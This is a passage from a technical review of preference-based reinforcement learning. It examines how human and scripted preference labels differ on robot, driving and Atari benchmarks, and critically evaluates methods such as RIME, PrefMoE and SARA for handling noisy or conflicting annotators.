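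Ten labels are a weak test of how people differ from a program. If a person and the scripted teacher agree on 95% of all pairs, there is a 60% chance that they label the same ten pairs identically, and the two experiments then have the same input. The result shows that a careful person can supply ten usable labels, but it is much weaker evidence of what happens when workers answer 2,000 queries and get a few percent wrong.

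### Physical robots

Human labels should be most valuable on a physical robot. In a simulator, a program can read the can's position at every step, so writing a task reward is fairly easy. On a real table, someone first has to measure what happened. Kim and colleagues cite earlier projects that used thermal cameras, accelerometers or motion trackers to build a reward, and Luu and colleagues add tactile sensors to the list. A person can often judge the behaviour from an ordinary video.

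Luu and colleagues also tested their method on tabletop manipulation with a physical robot, and they report that it learned effective policies from a small number of labels. The method suits physical robots because its automatic labelling step needs only video, which an ordinary camera can record. They tested it in simulation with distracting changes to the image, which any camera in a real room will also encounter.

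Kim and colleagues, An and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues trained and tested all their robots in simulation, and none of their released labels are for recordings of a physical robot. Labels for such recordings would be as easy to share as the existing ones but harder to reuse, because each new policy would have to run on a real arm to be scored.

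## When people disagree with the task reward, is it error or information?

The answer depends on the task. In the published examples from walking and maze navigation, the human label is right and the scripted teacher's is wrong, mostly because the clip ends before the consequences affect the reward. On one driving task, a policy trained on crowdsourced labels succeeded far more often than policies trained on scripted labels or the task reward. On the pen task, the labels look close to random when judged by the task reward, and nobody has shown what else they might record. For flips and human-like walking, the task reward is the wrong standard for judging labels.

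### How often do people and the task reward disagree?

Kim and colleagues compared their own labels with the scripted teacher's on each task. They plotted the agreement rates and described the disagreement as "quite high across all tasks", but gave no figures in the text.

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the Preference Transformer project's human labels for the pen task contradict the task reward. The share was 60% of the 100 labels for the human demonstrations and 55% of the 100 for the cloned data. They give no rate for the other human labels they used, 200 comparisons for a button-pressing task in Meta-World. Anyone could calculate the rate for the other D4RL label sets, because the recordings include the task reward at every step.

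If an annotator chose between clips by tossing a coin, about 50% of the labels would contradict the reward, and they would carry no information about which clip earned more. If 60% of the labels contradict the reward, they do carry some information, because reversing every label would identify the higher-earning clip 60% of the time. Carelessness alone can't produce a 60% rate, because an annotator who judges some pairs well and guesses on the rest would contradict the reward less than 50% of the time.

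Chance can produce a result in which more than half the labels contradict the reward, since there are only 100 labels per dataset. A hundred coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40 about 6% of the time, and at least as unevenly as 55 to 45 about 37% of the time. Across the two datasets, 115 of 200 labels contradict the reward, and a coin would give a split that uneven about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the labels agree with the reward less often than a coin would, but strong evidence against the usual simulated teachers' assumption that a person follows the task reward and errs on 10% or 20% of the queries.

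### What could explain the pen labels?

How ties were counted could explain why the contradiction rate exceeds 50%. Kim and colleagues' procedure lets annotators give a neutral answer, and Yang and colleagues don't say whether they counted neutral answers as contradictions. Suppose 20 of the 100 answers were neutral and all 20 were counted as contradictions. A total of 60 contradictions would then include 40 among the 80 definite answers, which is exactly chance. A total of 55 would include 35, or 44%. Even then, the labels would be little better than guesses about the task reward.

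Honest error is plausible if the clips were hard to tell apart. The human dataset consists of demonstrations, so many pairs probably show two competent attempts. The summed rewards of two such clips will still differ, perhaps because one hand got the pen into position slightly sooner, and the scripted teacher prefers the one with the higher total, however small the gap. A person can't see a gap that small and has to guess. If so, the disagreements should be concentrated in pairs with nearly equal rewards, and the label files alone would be enough to check this. Yang and colleagues report only the overall disagreement rate.

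Short clips are a less likely cause, because the pen clips last 100 steps, twice as long as the ones Yuan and colleagues used for the same task. But Yang and colleagues describe the pen reward as sparse. If neither clip contains any reward, the sums are equal, and the contradiction rate again depends on how they counted ties.

A different criterion among annotators would explain a disagreement rate above 50% more naturally than random mistakes would. Over a whole clip, the task reward favours a pen that is in position from the start, while an annotator without instructions may prefer the clip in which the hand skilfully turns the pen into place. Yuan and colleagues wrote a rule against this preference, but the Preference Transformer paper has no instructions for the pen task. An annotator who rewarded visible turning would consistently contradict the task reward, and the labels would contain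 real information about a goal other than the one the benchmark scores.

Finally, the files or the analysis could contain a fault. Kim and colleagues write 1 when the second clip is better, and Yang and colleagues write 1 when the first clip is better. A program that reads one format as the other reverses every label, so rates of 40% and 45% become 60% and 55%. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Yang and colleagues say they used the original data and code without relabelling, but the analysis could still have read the labels the wrong way round. Watching ten of the disputed pairs would probably show whether it did.

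The trained policies' scores don't help much in choosing between these explanations. With the same labels, Yang and colleagues' own method scored 70.2 on the human demonstrations and 89.0 on the cloned data. If the labels were pure noise, or reversed, those scores must have come from something else, probably imitation. Their method normally learns from recordings without imitating them, but it failed on the pen task until they added components, including one for imitating the recorded actions.

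LiRE, which ranks many segments in one list, scored only 4.5 and 14.4 with these labels. It fits a reward model and then runs IQL, so a misleading reward can do more damage. Yang and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to LiRE's need for the same segments to appear in several comparisons.

Two more training runs, neither of which Yang and colleagues report, would separate the explanations better. The first would shuffle the pen labels at random. If the score stayed the same, the labels had contributed nothing. The second would reverse every label. If the score rose, either the file or the annotator's criterion was the wrong way round.

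### What did the artificial noise show?

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on a different robot, the four-legged Quadruped from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated tasks. They used this suite for most of their experiments because, on D4RL, offline methods can score well even with a wrong reward. The Quadruped data contain five million steps recorded from an agent that explored without any task. For each of four tasks (running, walking, standing and jumping), a scripted teacher compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips, and the researchers corrupted some of the answers.

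The method first learns from the unlabelled recordings which states tend to follow each action. It then uses the labels to find a task vector, a list of numbers that matches the preferred clips better than the rejected ones, and the policy takes this vector as an input. Its score fell gradually as more labels were corrupted, and at 20% it was still higher than the competing methods' scores. Near 50%, both this method and DPPO, the competitor in that part of the test, did much worse, and the gap between them narrowed.

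Yang and colleagues conclude that human label quality is the main limit on their pen results, but their noise test gives little support for this. No method can learn the task if a program reverses half of the labels at random, so performance was certain to collapse as the share of reversed labels approached 50%. The test shows how random errors affect training on Quadruped, but it doesn't show that the pen labels contain random errors. An annotator who consistently judged by a different goal would contradict the task reward at the same rate but affect training very differently.

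The two noise levels may not be comparable either. According to the main text, the program flips labels, but the appendix says it replaces a definite answer with either the opposite answer or a tie. If the two replacements are equally likely, then at 50% noise half of the definite labels are still correct, a quarter are reversed and a quarter are ties. Correct labels then outnumber reversed ones two to one, whereas in the pen data, measured the same way, wrong labels outnumber correct ones. The number of labels also differs, and a method can average out random errors much better with 2,000 labels than with 100.

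### Cases where the person looks right

Kim and colleagues' examples are the best-known case for treating disagreement as information. In one pair from a large maze, the scripted teacher prefers an ant nearer the goal but overturned, while the person prefers the ant still on its feet. In a Walker2d pair, the scripted teacher's choice ignores that the robot is falling. In another AntMaze pair, the person considers which way the ant is heading and the scripted teacher does not.

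In the Walker2d example, the problem may be that the clip is too short, not that the task reward is defective. The reward for each step is roughly the forward speed plus a bonus for staying up. Suppose one robot walks steadily at 2 metres per second and earns 3 points per step, or 300 points in a 100-step clip. Another lunges at 2.5 metres per second, earns 350 points and falls just after the clip ends. The scripted teacher prefers the second robot. But the fall ends the episode, so the second robot's total stays near 350, while the first can earn 3,000 points over 1,000 steps. A person who prefers the steady robot disagrees with the scripted teacher but agrees with the task reward over the whole episode.

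Kim and colleagues note that Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had already seen people and scripted teachers disagree in simple grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square (*Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, 2022). Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have done, rather than by the sum of its rewards. In IQL's notation, the regret of one step is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, where the star means that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. A clip's regret is the sum over its steps.

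In the Walker2d example, suppose the best possible result from the starting position is 3,000 points. The steady robot gives up none of them, so its regret is zero. The lunging robot ends with about 350 points, so its regret is about 2,650, and an annotator who judges by regret chooses the steady robot. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted real people's choices better than summed reward.

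Regret also distinguishes between clips that earn no reward. If two ants are far from the goal, one walking towards it and the other away, both have a summed reward of zero, but the second has higher regret because it is losing time or its chance to arrive. However, calculating regret requires the best possible values. A program can compute these exactly in a small grid world, but would have to estimate them for a simulated robot. Nobody in this literature has tested the regret account on the D4RL labels.

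It is also unclear what the person who judged the overturned ant disagreed with. The AntMaze task reward is zero except at the goal, so a scripted teacher that follows it has no basis for preferring the nearer of two ants that are both far away. Yet Kim and colleagues explain the scripted teacher's choice by the ant's distance to the goal. They may have used a separate distance-based reward for the AntMaze labels. The scores suggest this too, since Preference Transformer learned to solve the medium mazes from only 100 scripted labels. If so, the example shows that the person's judgement was better than a distance rule, and the benchmark's own reward did not favour either ant.

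If the scripted teacher did use the sparse reward, the disagreement rate for AntMaze means very little. Suppose one clip in twenty includes the goal. Then both clips score zero in about 90% of pairs, and the published formula doesn't break the tie. Many programs return the first clip in a tie. A person will prefer the second clip about half the time, so these pairs alone would produce a disagreement rate of about 45%, even if the person judged every pair perfectly.

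These examples show that some disagreements are information, but Kim and colleagues selected them and don't report how many of the others are similar. A direct test would check, for each disputed query, which robot earned more reward in the rest of its recording. If people are predicting the future, they should be right more often than the scripted teacher. The recordings contain the data needed for this test, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report running it.

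Policy scores are a weaker test, and they don't show a general advantage for human labels. On locomotion and AntMaze, policies trained on human labels mostly scored about the same as those trained on scripted labels, or lower. If people often disagree with the task reward but the final scores are similar, the disagreements may be partly right and partly wrong, or the scores on these tasks may not depend much on the labels.

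### Driving

Yuan and colleagues' driving tasks are a better test because success can be measured by whether the car reaches its goal, independently of summed reward. The table gives success rates in percent for IQL over three training runs.

| Task | Task reward | Scripted labels | Crowdsourced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn at a crossing | 53 ± 3 | 52 ± 3 | 70 ± 3 |
| Cruising | 71 ± 3 | 55 ± 1 | 62 ± 3 |
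| Avoiding a dangerous lane change | 85 ± 4 | 81 ± 3 | 80 ± 3 |
| **Average** | 70 | 63 | 71 |

On the left turn, the policy trained on crowdsourced labels had a success rate 17 points higher than the one trained on the task reward, a gap far larger than the spread between runs. On cruising, crowdsourced labels beat scripted ones by 7 points but did 9 points worse than the task reward. On the third task, crowdsourced and scripted labels did equally well. Crowdsourced labels and the task reward had equal averages even though crowdsourced labels did much better on the left turn and worse on cruising.

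The researchers designed the driving reward by hand, and its components suggest why scripted labels fail. At each step, the car earns points equal to the distance it travels, plus 0.3 if it is in the right lane. It earns 20 points for reaching the goal. It loses 40 points for a collision, 6 for mistakes such as leaving the road, 1 for each lane change and 0.3 for each step it takes.

If the distance is in metres, a car that covers 50 metres in a five-second clip (about average for the left turn) and then hits the vehicle in front earns 50 − 40 = 10 points. A car that waits behind stopped traffic for the whole clip earns nothing for distance. The lane bonus and the time penalty cancel out for both cars, so the scripted teacher ranks the crash higher.

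The workers' instructions reverse this choice, because they rank finishing first, avoiding a crash second and speed third. In a matching example from Yuan and colleagues, the policy trained on the task reward failed to slow down at the crossing and ran into the vehicle ahead, while the policy trained on crowdsourced labels stopped, waited and then completed the turn.

The short clip can't be the whole explanation, because IQL with the full task reward did no better than IQL with scripted labels on the left turn. That reward covers entire episodes, so a car that crashes also loses everything it could have earned later. The hand-written reward may be hard to learn from, or badly balanced. As published, one of its terms oddly gives a car that ends within 20 metres of the goal a fifth of its remaining distance, so stopping 20 metres short earns 4 points and stopping 1 metre short earns 0.2. This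 may be a misprint, but it shows how easily mistakes get into a reward with eight components.

The labels evidently contain useful information on the left turn, but most of it probably comes from the researchers' ranking of the outcomes, which a program could have applied about as well. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for using ranked rules instead of a weighted sum than for using human judgement instead of a formula.

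Yuan and colleagues also say that the policy trained on human labels drove more conservatively and followed the rules better. Their other measurements give this claim limited support. On the left turn, that policy was slightly faster than the one trained on the task reward, at 10.0 metres per second against 9.8. It was slower only when cruising, at 12.6 against 13.7. Their comfort measure, which adds up sudden changes in acceleration and turning, was nearly the same for both policies on all three tasks.

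The recordings also limit how much the results can show. For each scenario, 800 of the 1,000 recorded drives came from an agent that succeeded 40% to 80% of the time, and 200 came from one that succeeded at least 95% of the time. The recorded drives therefore succeeded about 51% to 84% of the time on average. Eight of the nine results in the table fall in that range, and the ninth is 85%. None of the rewards produced a policy as reliable as the better agent.

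### Atari games

Yuan and colleagues found differences in the same direction in all five Atari games, but most are small. They used a version of CQL for games with a fixed set of moves and a reward model that takes screen images directly as input. The table shows game scores over three runs.

| Game | Task reward | Scripted labels | Crowdsourced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
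| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Q*bert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Crowdsourced labels beat scripted ones in all five games. If the two were equally good, this would happen about once in 32 tries. But only Breakout shows a clear difference. In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the gap is far smaller than the spread between runs (in Pong it is 0.1 points). The Q*bert gap is large but uncertain, because the runs with scripted labels varied so much.

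Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details in the game that a simple sum of rewards misses. This can't mean that people had a better goal, at least in Breakout, Enduro and Q*bert, where the instructions told workers to prefer the clip with more points. In Breakout, the policy trained directly on the score did much better than either policy trained on labels, so the score is a good guide to playing the game, and the scripted labels lost most of the information in it.

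The likely reason is again clip length, because many pairs of two-second clips probably end with equal scores. A scripted teacher that has to choose between them gives an arbitrary answer. A person can choose "equal", or may notice that one player has just missed the ball, which loses a life but no points. Yuan and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they could by letting the scripted teacher answer "equal" or by giving it longer clips.

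### Goals that the task reward leaves out

In all of these cases, people and the scripted teacher were trying to judge roughly the same task, but for some behaviours they aren't. Kim and colleagues taught Hopper to do double backflips using 300 of their own labels, and Yuan and colleagues taught a two-legged walker to do repeated front flips using 200. Hopper's task reward favours moving forward and staying upright, so a scripted teacher would usually prefer a robot that hops along normally to one in the middle of a flip. An annotator who labelled every flip query correctly could disagree with the task reward almost every time.

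In this case, a rate far above 50% would show only that the two have different goals. The same rate on the pen task is harder to interpret because nobody published the annotator's goal.

The flip experiments are good evidence that a few hundred labels can communicate a goal the benchmark doesn't contain. They don't show how accurate the labels were, and neither group reports how often the robot landed a flip. A programmer could probably write a reward for flips too, because the robot's state includes its tilt and rotation speed, but would have to work out how to reward the second rotation and a safe landing.

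Some of the walker's attributes are physical quantities, so the accuracy of their labels can be checked. Yuan and colleagues used the workers' comparisons to train a network that rates the strength of each of the five attributes in a clip from 0 to 1, then trained a policy that takes the desired strengths as an input. In one run of 1,000 steps, they changed the desired speed every 200 steps, from 0.1 to 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 and back to 1.0, and the walker's measured speed changed accordingly. Its torso height also followed a changing target.

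People's judgements of these two attributes agreed with a measurement well enough to control the robot. This suggests that paid workers are careful and experienced enough to judge movement from short videos, at least when each question covers one visible quality. We can't infer from this how well they weigh several qualities against each other, which the ordinary locomotion labels require.

There is no measurement of "humanness" to check labels against. When Yuan and colleagues set the humanness target to 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0, the five evaluators mostly ranked the resulting walks as intended. A worker's humanness label can be wrong only in the sense that most other people would have answered differently, and checking this requires several people's answers to the same query.

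## Can a learning method compensate for unreliable or conflicting annotators?

A learning method can compensate for random mistakes if clearly fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Annotators who want different things are harder to handle, because the method needs to know who gave each answer or see several people's answers to the same query. Each record in the released label sets contains only two segments and one answer.

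### Wrong answers and different criteria

Suppose 100 people compare a clip of a robot walking steadily but slowly with a clip of it walking fast but unsteadily. Sixty care more about stability and forty care more about speed, so 60% of the labels favour the steady clip. A single reward model fits these labels best by predicting 60%, which in the Bradley-Terry formula means a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ between the two clips' summed rewards. A policy that maximises this reward always walks steadily, so it does not satisfy the forty people who wanted speed.

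If all 100 people instead prefer the steady clip but each presses the wrong key 40% of the time, the labels again split 60 to 40 and the gap is again 0.41. The robot learns the same walk, but now it is the one everyone wanted. We can't tell from the answers to this one query whether people disagreed or pressed the wrong key.

Other queries can distinguish a divided crowd from a careless one. If both crowds compare a robot that is steady and fast with one that is unsteady and slow, the divided crowd agrees completely, while the careless crowd still splits 60 to 40. Knowing who gave each answer helps even more. Across ten pairs that each set a fast, unsteady robot against a slow, steady one, a person who values speed picks the fast robot every time. A careless person who prefers stability would do so in about one of every 10,000 such sets of ten.

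Extra labels average out random mistakes, because the right answer remains the most common one. But when annotators use conflicting criteria, extra labels only make the estimate of the 60:40 split more precise.

### How RIME filters suspect labels

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for handling random labelling mistakes in online training. It relies on the finding that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise errors, so a label that strongly contradicts a partly trained reward model is probably wrong.

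The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. For each label, RIME calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the label and the model's prediction. For a definite answer this is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer. RIME then does one of three things each time it updates the reward model:

1. If the divergence is below a lower threshold, it uses the label.
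2. If the divergence is above $3\ln 10 \approx 6.9$, it flips the label. The model then gives the annotator's answer less than one chance in 1,000.
3. If the divergence is in between, it leaves the label out of that update.

The lower threshold changes during training:

$$\tau = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta s$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels that RIME trusted at the last update, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the divergences. The first two terms estimate the smallest loss a wrong label can have. For example, if every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho = 0.5$, the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. It therefore gives a wrong answer at most 39%, so a wrong label has a loss of at least 0.93, which the formula approximates as 0.94. The last term adds tolerance while the robot's behaviour is still changing,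 and $\beta$ falls from 3 to 1 during training.

The threshold settled at 0.97 on a two-legged walking task and at 0.71 on a button-pressing task. RIME therefore used only labels to which the model gave a probability of at least 38% and 49%, respectively. In the divided crowd, the model gives the speed-lovers' answer a probability of 40%, so RIME would keep those labels at the first threshold and drop them at the second. In the second case, the model would train only on votes for stability and become more confident, and RIME may eventually flip the speed-lovers' labels into votes for stability too.

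The filter is least reliable at the start, before the reward model has been trained. Online methods often let the robot explore before anyone labels its behaviour, giving it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Cheng and colleagues train the reward model to predict this bonus during exploration, so it doesn't start from random values. With 30% of labels wrong, the walker's return was 741 with this warm start and 457 without it.

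RIME's main tests used a scripted teacher that made random mistakes, at five error rates up to 30%. RIME clearly beat four earlier methods on five of six tasks and tied with the best of them on the sixth. More labels helped, as expected when mistakes are random. At a 30% error rate, doubling the labels from 500 to 1,000 raised the walker's return from 493 to 741. But at 45%, the return was only 164 with 1,000 labels, and even 10,000 labels raised it only to 313.

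Cheng and colleagues also recruited five students who knew nothing about robotics and told them only that Hopper should do backflips. Each student gave 100 labels for training RIME, comparing clips without knowing whether they came from RIME or from PEBBLE, the method RIME builds on. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a backflip reward written by experts. RIME still learned consecutive backflips and did much better than PEBBLE.

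That is surprising because random flips at 40% made RIME fail on the scripted running task. The tasks differ, and the students' mistakes also probably weren't random. As with the pen labels, some may have come from near-ties, where a wrong answer does little harm, and others from a different idea of the goal. Cheng and colleagues write that the difference between real and simulated errors needs more study. Their test can't show what happens when annotators disagree, because they trained a separate robot on each student's labels.

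### Adapting the filter to fixed recordings

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the only published test of RIME on Uni-RLHF's crowdsourced labels, using it as a baseline. Its offline version of RIME also has three networks and flips labels above the same upper limit of 6.9. Each flip lasts for one pass through the data and is then undone, so the decision can change on a later pass. The tolerance $\beta$ falls from 3 to 1 over the first 3,000 of 10,000 passes.

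Recorded data have no exploration phase, and the recipe they describe has no replacement for the warm start. They also write that the method excludes samples "below" the trust threshold, which would discard the labels the model agrees with most. This is probably a mistake in the text, but if the code does the same, the baseline is broken.

### PrefMoE: four reward experts

Yuan, Wang and colleagues argue that one reward model has to average incompatible criteria when annotators disagree. PrefMoE instead combines four smaller reward models, called experts. It extends PrefMMT, an earlier transformer reward model that processes states and actions separately before combining them. PrefMoE scores a clip in four steps:

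1. Two shared encoders process the sequence of states and the sequence of actions.
2. The method averages their outputs over the whole clip, and a small network turns this average into four weights that add up to 1.
3. Each expert relates the states to the actions in its own way and gives a reward to every step.
4. The final reward for a step is the weighted sum of the four.

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and the experts score a step 1, −1, 0.5 and 0.5, the step's reward is 0.3. Training uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss, plus a small penalty when the experts' average weights move away from a quarter each. Without the penalty, one expert dominated the weighting within 1,000 passes. When PrefMoE assigns rewards to the recordings, it recalculates the weights for a sliding window of recent steps.

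PrefMoE's weights depend on the clip, not the annotator, so two people who disagree about the same pair get the same weights, rewards and prediction. For the steady and fast robots, its best prediction is 60%, the same as a single model's, and its policy would also ignore the minority's preference.

A learning method with several experts can represent a criterion that changes with the situation, which is useful even when annotators agree. Yuan, Wang and colleagues suggest that on Hopper one expert specialised in stability and another in forward progress. A single careful annotator following Uni-RLHF's Hopper rules, which put steadiness before distance, would produce the same pattern.

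### Results on crowdsourced labels

The table shows normalised scores for policies trained with IQL on Uni-RLHF's labels, with the standard deviation over five seeds.

| Dataset | Markovian | RIME offline | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 69.9 ± 7.4 | 70.1 ± 5.9 | 79.8 ± 5.0 | 83.7 ± 1.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 35.0 ± 7.9 | 42.4 ± 6.1 | 47.0 ± 5.3 | 56.3 ± 4.1 |
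| Walker2d medium-expert | 96.4 ± 2.9 | 96.5 ± 3.4 | 107.2 ± 2.4 | 108.4 ± 0.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 68.3 ± 4.6 | 72.8 ± 13.7 | 70.4 ± 2.1 | 79.1 ± 5.4 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 67.0 ± 5.7 | 77.3 ± 4.8 | 81.4 ± 6.5 | 87.6 ± 4.3 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 27.5 ± 4.5 | 44.8 ± 9.3 | 78.6 ± 3.2 | 85.8 ± 2.1 |
| **Locomotion average** | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| AntMaze large-play | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 10.4 ± 2.3 | 36.8 ± 2.4 | 44.8 ± 2.2 |
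| AntMaze medium-play | 44.8 ± 4.8 | 51.2 ± 4.5 | 60.4 ± 3.4 | 65.1 ± 3.1 |
| **AntMaze average** | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |

PrefMoE has the highest score on all eight datasets. Its lead over PrefMMT is larger than either method's standard deviation on the three medium-replay and two AntMaze datasets, but not on the three medium-expert datasets. The published locomotion average for PrefMoE is 84.3, but the six locomotion scores average 83.5, so its locomotion lead over PrefMMT is 6.1 points instead of the reported 6.9.

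The spread across seeds reflects only variation in training, since every run uses the same labels. It is also suspiciously small for these tasks. On Hopper medium-expert, Kim and colleagues' eight runs had standard deviations of 24 to 38, while the standard deviations here are between 4 and 7.

The Markovian baseline is weak as well. It scored 27.5 on Hopper medium-replay, where Uni-RLHF's own Markovian model, using IQL and the same source of labels, scored 87.1, slightly above PrefMoE's 85.8. The comparison with PrefMMT is more reliable, because PrefMoE with one expert is identical to PrefMMT. According to Yuan, Wang and colleagues, the locomotion average rose by 4.2 points with two experts and another 2.7 with four. They did not test four experts with fixed, equal weights, so the gain may come from averaging several models rather than choosing between them.

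Parts of the written analysis contradict the results. The text explains why PrefMMT beats PrefMoE on the medium maze, but PrefMoE scored almost five points higher there. It also says that RIME's filter lowers performance on most expert datasets, although RIME scored at least as high as the Markovian model on all three of them.

On five Meta-World manipulation tasks, with labels from ten annotators who were not part of Uni-RLHF, PrefMoE averaged 74.6% success and PrefMMT 73.4%. PrefMoE did better on three tasks and worse on two, and the average difference is within the spread. RIME's filter gave no benefit on these tasks, averaging 62.5% compared with 62.7% for the plain Markovian model.

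### Adding errors and adding annotators

Yuan, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of random mistakes by flipping an additional 10, 20 or 30% of the crowdsourced locomotion labels. Each additional 10 percentage points of flipped labels lowered the average score by about 3.4 points for PrefMoE, 6.8 for PrefMMT and 2.5 for RIME. PrefMMT still scored higher than RIME at 10%, but lower at 20%. At 30%, PrefMoE scored about 74, which was 88% of its original score, while RIME scored 59.8 and PrefMMT 57.0.

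PrefMoE therefore tolerates random errors well, although it was designed for conflicting criteria. Yuan, Wang and colleagues think the weights steer mislabelled clips towards one general-purpose expert. Averaging four models would also reduce the damage from random errors, and the paper doesn't test which explanation is right.

Their other experiment comes closer to testing conflict between real people. They trained each method on the same total number of pairs, labeled by 10, 25, 50 or 100 workers. They plot the scores but don't list them. As the number of workers grew, PrefMoE's score hardly changed, while PrefMMT's fell the most. The gap between them was negligible with 10 workers and substantial with 100. RIME and the Markovian model declined modestly.

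It is hard to see how the PrefMoE experiment was set up. Uni-RLHF's records, as Yuan, Hao and colleagues define them, don't include the worker's identity, and the PrefMoE paper doesn't explain how labels were matched to workers. The number of labels used is also unclear. If 100 workers shared a dataset's 2,000 queries equally, any ten of them answered only 200. Keeping the total equal would then mean using 200 labels for every pool, which the paper doesn't mention.

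Even if the selection worked, a decline with pool size could come from more careless workers or from more points of view. Yuan, Wang and colleagues give examples of workers contradicting each other and of one worker contradicting an earlier answer, but they don't report how often either happened or check whether different experts match different workers. Uni-RLHF's written rules and accuracy filter should have made strong conflicts over criteria rare in this set. The experiment can't separate the remaining conflict from carelessness.

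### SARA: similarity to preferred clips

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (SARA), deal with wrong labels by grouping clips instead of using the individual comparisons. All the preferred clips go into one group and all the rejected clips into another, while clips from a tie go into both. If 20% of 100 definite labels are wrong, the preferred group has 80 clips that belong there and 20 that don't, so the groups still differ clearly.

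One transformer turns each clip into a vector. The method then randomly splits the preferred clips into two halves, does the same for the rejected clips, and uses a second transformer to summarise each half as one vector. Training pulls the two preferred summaries together, pulls the two rejected summaries together, and pushes preferred and rejected summaries apart. The split changes on every pass through the data, so the networks can't rely on particular clips.

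Afterwards, a single fixed vector represents the preferred group. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between this vector and the vector for the behaviour so far. It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The weakness is that a clip's group depends on which clip it was compared with. A clip of a stumbling robot counts as preferred if the annotator chose it over a clip of a robot lying on the floor. Rajaram and colleagues plotted the clip vectors for Hopper medium-replay and found that preferred clips with a low task reward lay far from the group's summary, so the second transformer seems to discount them.

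The SARA experiments use expert labels from Kim and colleagues (Hopper and Walker2d) and An and colleagues (Franka Kitchen), with 0, 10, 20 or 40% of the definite answers randomly flipped. The table averages scores over six datasets, with eight seeds each. The second baseline is Preference Transformer with a rule that drops up to 30% of the labels, choosing those with the highest loss.

| Extra flips | Preference Transformer | Preference Transformer, dropping labels | DPPO | SARA |
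|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

On the human labels as collected, SARA leads Preference Transformer by only one point, which is negligible given standard deviations of up to 48 on individual datasets. Its lead grows to about ten points at 20%. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced the group summaries with individual clips and a Bradley-Terry reward model, the score on Hopper medium-replay at 20% fell from 82.9 to 64.2. This supports their explanation that the robustness comes from the grouping.

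The SARA paper reports a statistically significant advantage over every baseline ($p < 0.01$). The test treats the 24 combinations of dataset and error rate as independent, although each dataset contributes four of them. If each dataset's results are first averaged over the four error rates, the same test on six datasets gives $p \approx 0.06$ against Preference Transformer. SARA is probably more robust to random flips, but the evidence is weaker than the published p-value suggests.

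SARA doesn't resolve conflicting criteria either. In the divided crowd, its preferred group would contain 60 steady walks and 40 fast ones, and a single vector would have to represent both. Rajaram and colleagues suggest separating clips preferred for different reasons, such as fast and slow ones, but they note that someone would first have to create a dataset with such labels.

### Methods that track who gave each answer

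*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) combines several people's answers to the same query before training the reward model. It calculates how strongly the annotators' answers vary together across all queries and uses the main pattern to give each annotator a weight. Someone who often agrees with the others gets a large weight, and someone who answers at random gets a weight near zero. If one annotator with a weight of 0.6 prefers the first clip and two with weights of 0.2 each prefer the second, the first clip wins by 0.6 to 0.4, whereas an equal-weight majority vote would choose the second.

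All of the annotators were simulated. In crowds of 7, 11 and 15 with individual error rates mostly between 15 and 40%, the weighted vote was more accurate than the majority vote about 90% of the time, usually by up to four percentage points. The method could also detect a minority. In a crowd of 15, where 11 annotators rewarded Hopper for speed and four for jumping high, the weights separated the two groups early in training. Once the robot learned to do both, the groups stopped disagreeing and the weights no longer separated them.

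This requires every annotator to answer every query. For one Uni-RLHF dataset, 100 workers would have to give 200,000 answers, more than three times as many as the project collected across all its tasks. Chhan and colleagues add that public datasets of feedback from many people usually don't identify the annotators.

*Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) trains one reward model on inconsistent labels from many annotators and keeps the model's internal representation close to a fixed reference distribution. Cheng and colleagues write that this method needed about 100 times as many labels as RIME. It is unclear from their summary, or from a later one in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), whether the annotators were people or programs, so the paper can't count as evidence about real crowds.

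Kim, Lee and colleagues train a few reward models, one for each group of similar users. Their method, PREC, first learns to represent movements from unlabelled recordings. It then alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best explains their labels and refitting each model mainly to its own users' labels. Suppose a user prefers faster movements, and one model gives each of their answers an 80% chance while another gives it 20%. One label favours the first model by only 4 to 1, but ten such labels favour it by about a million to one.

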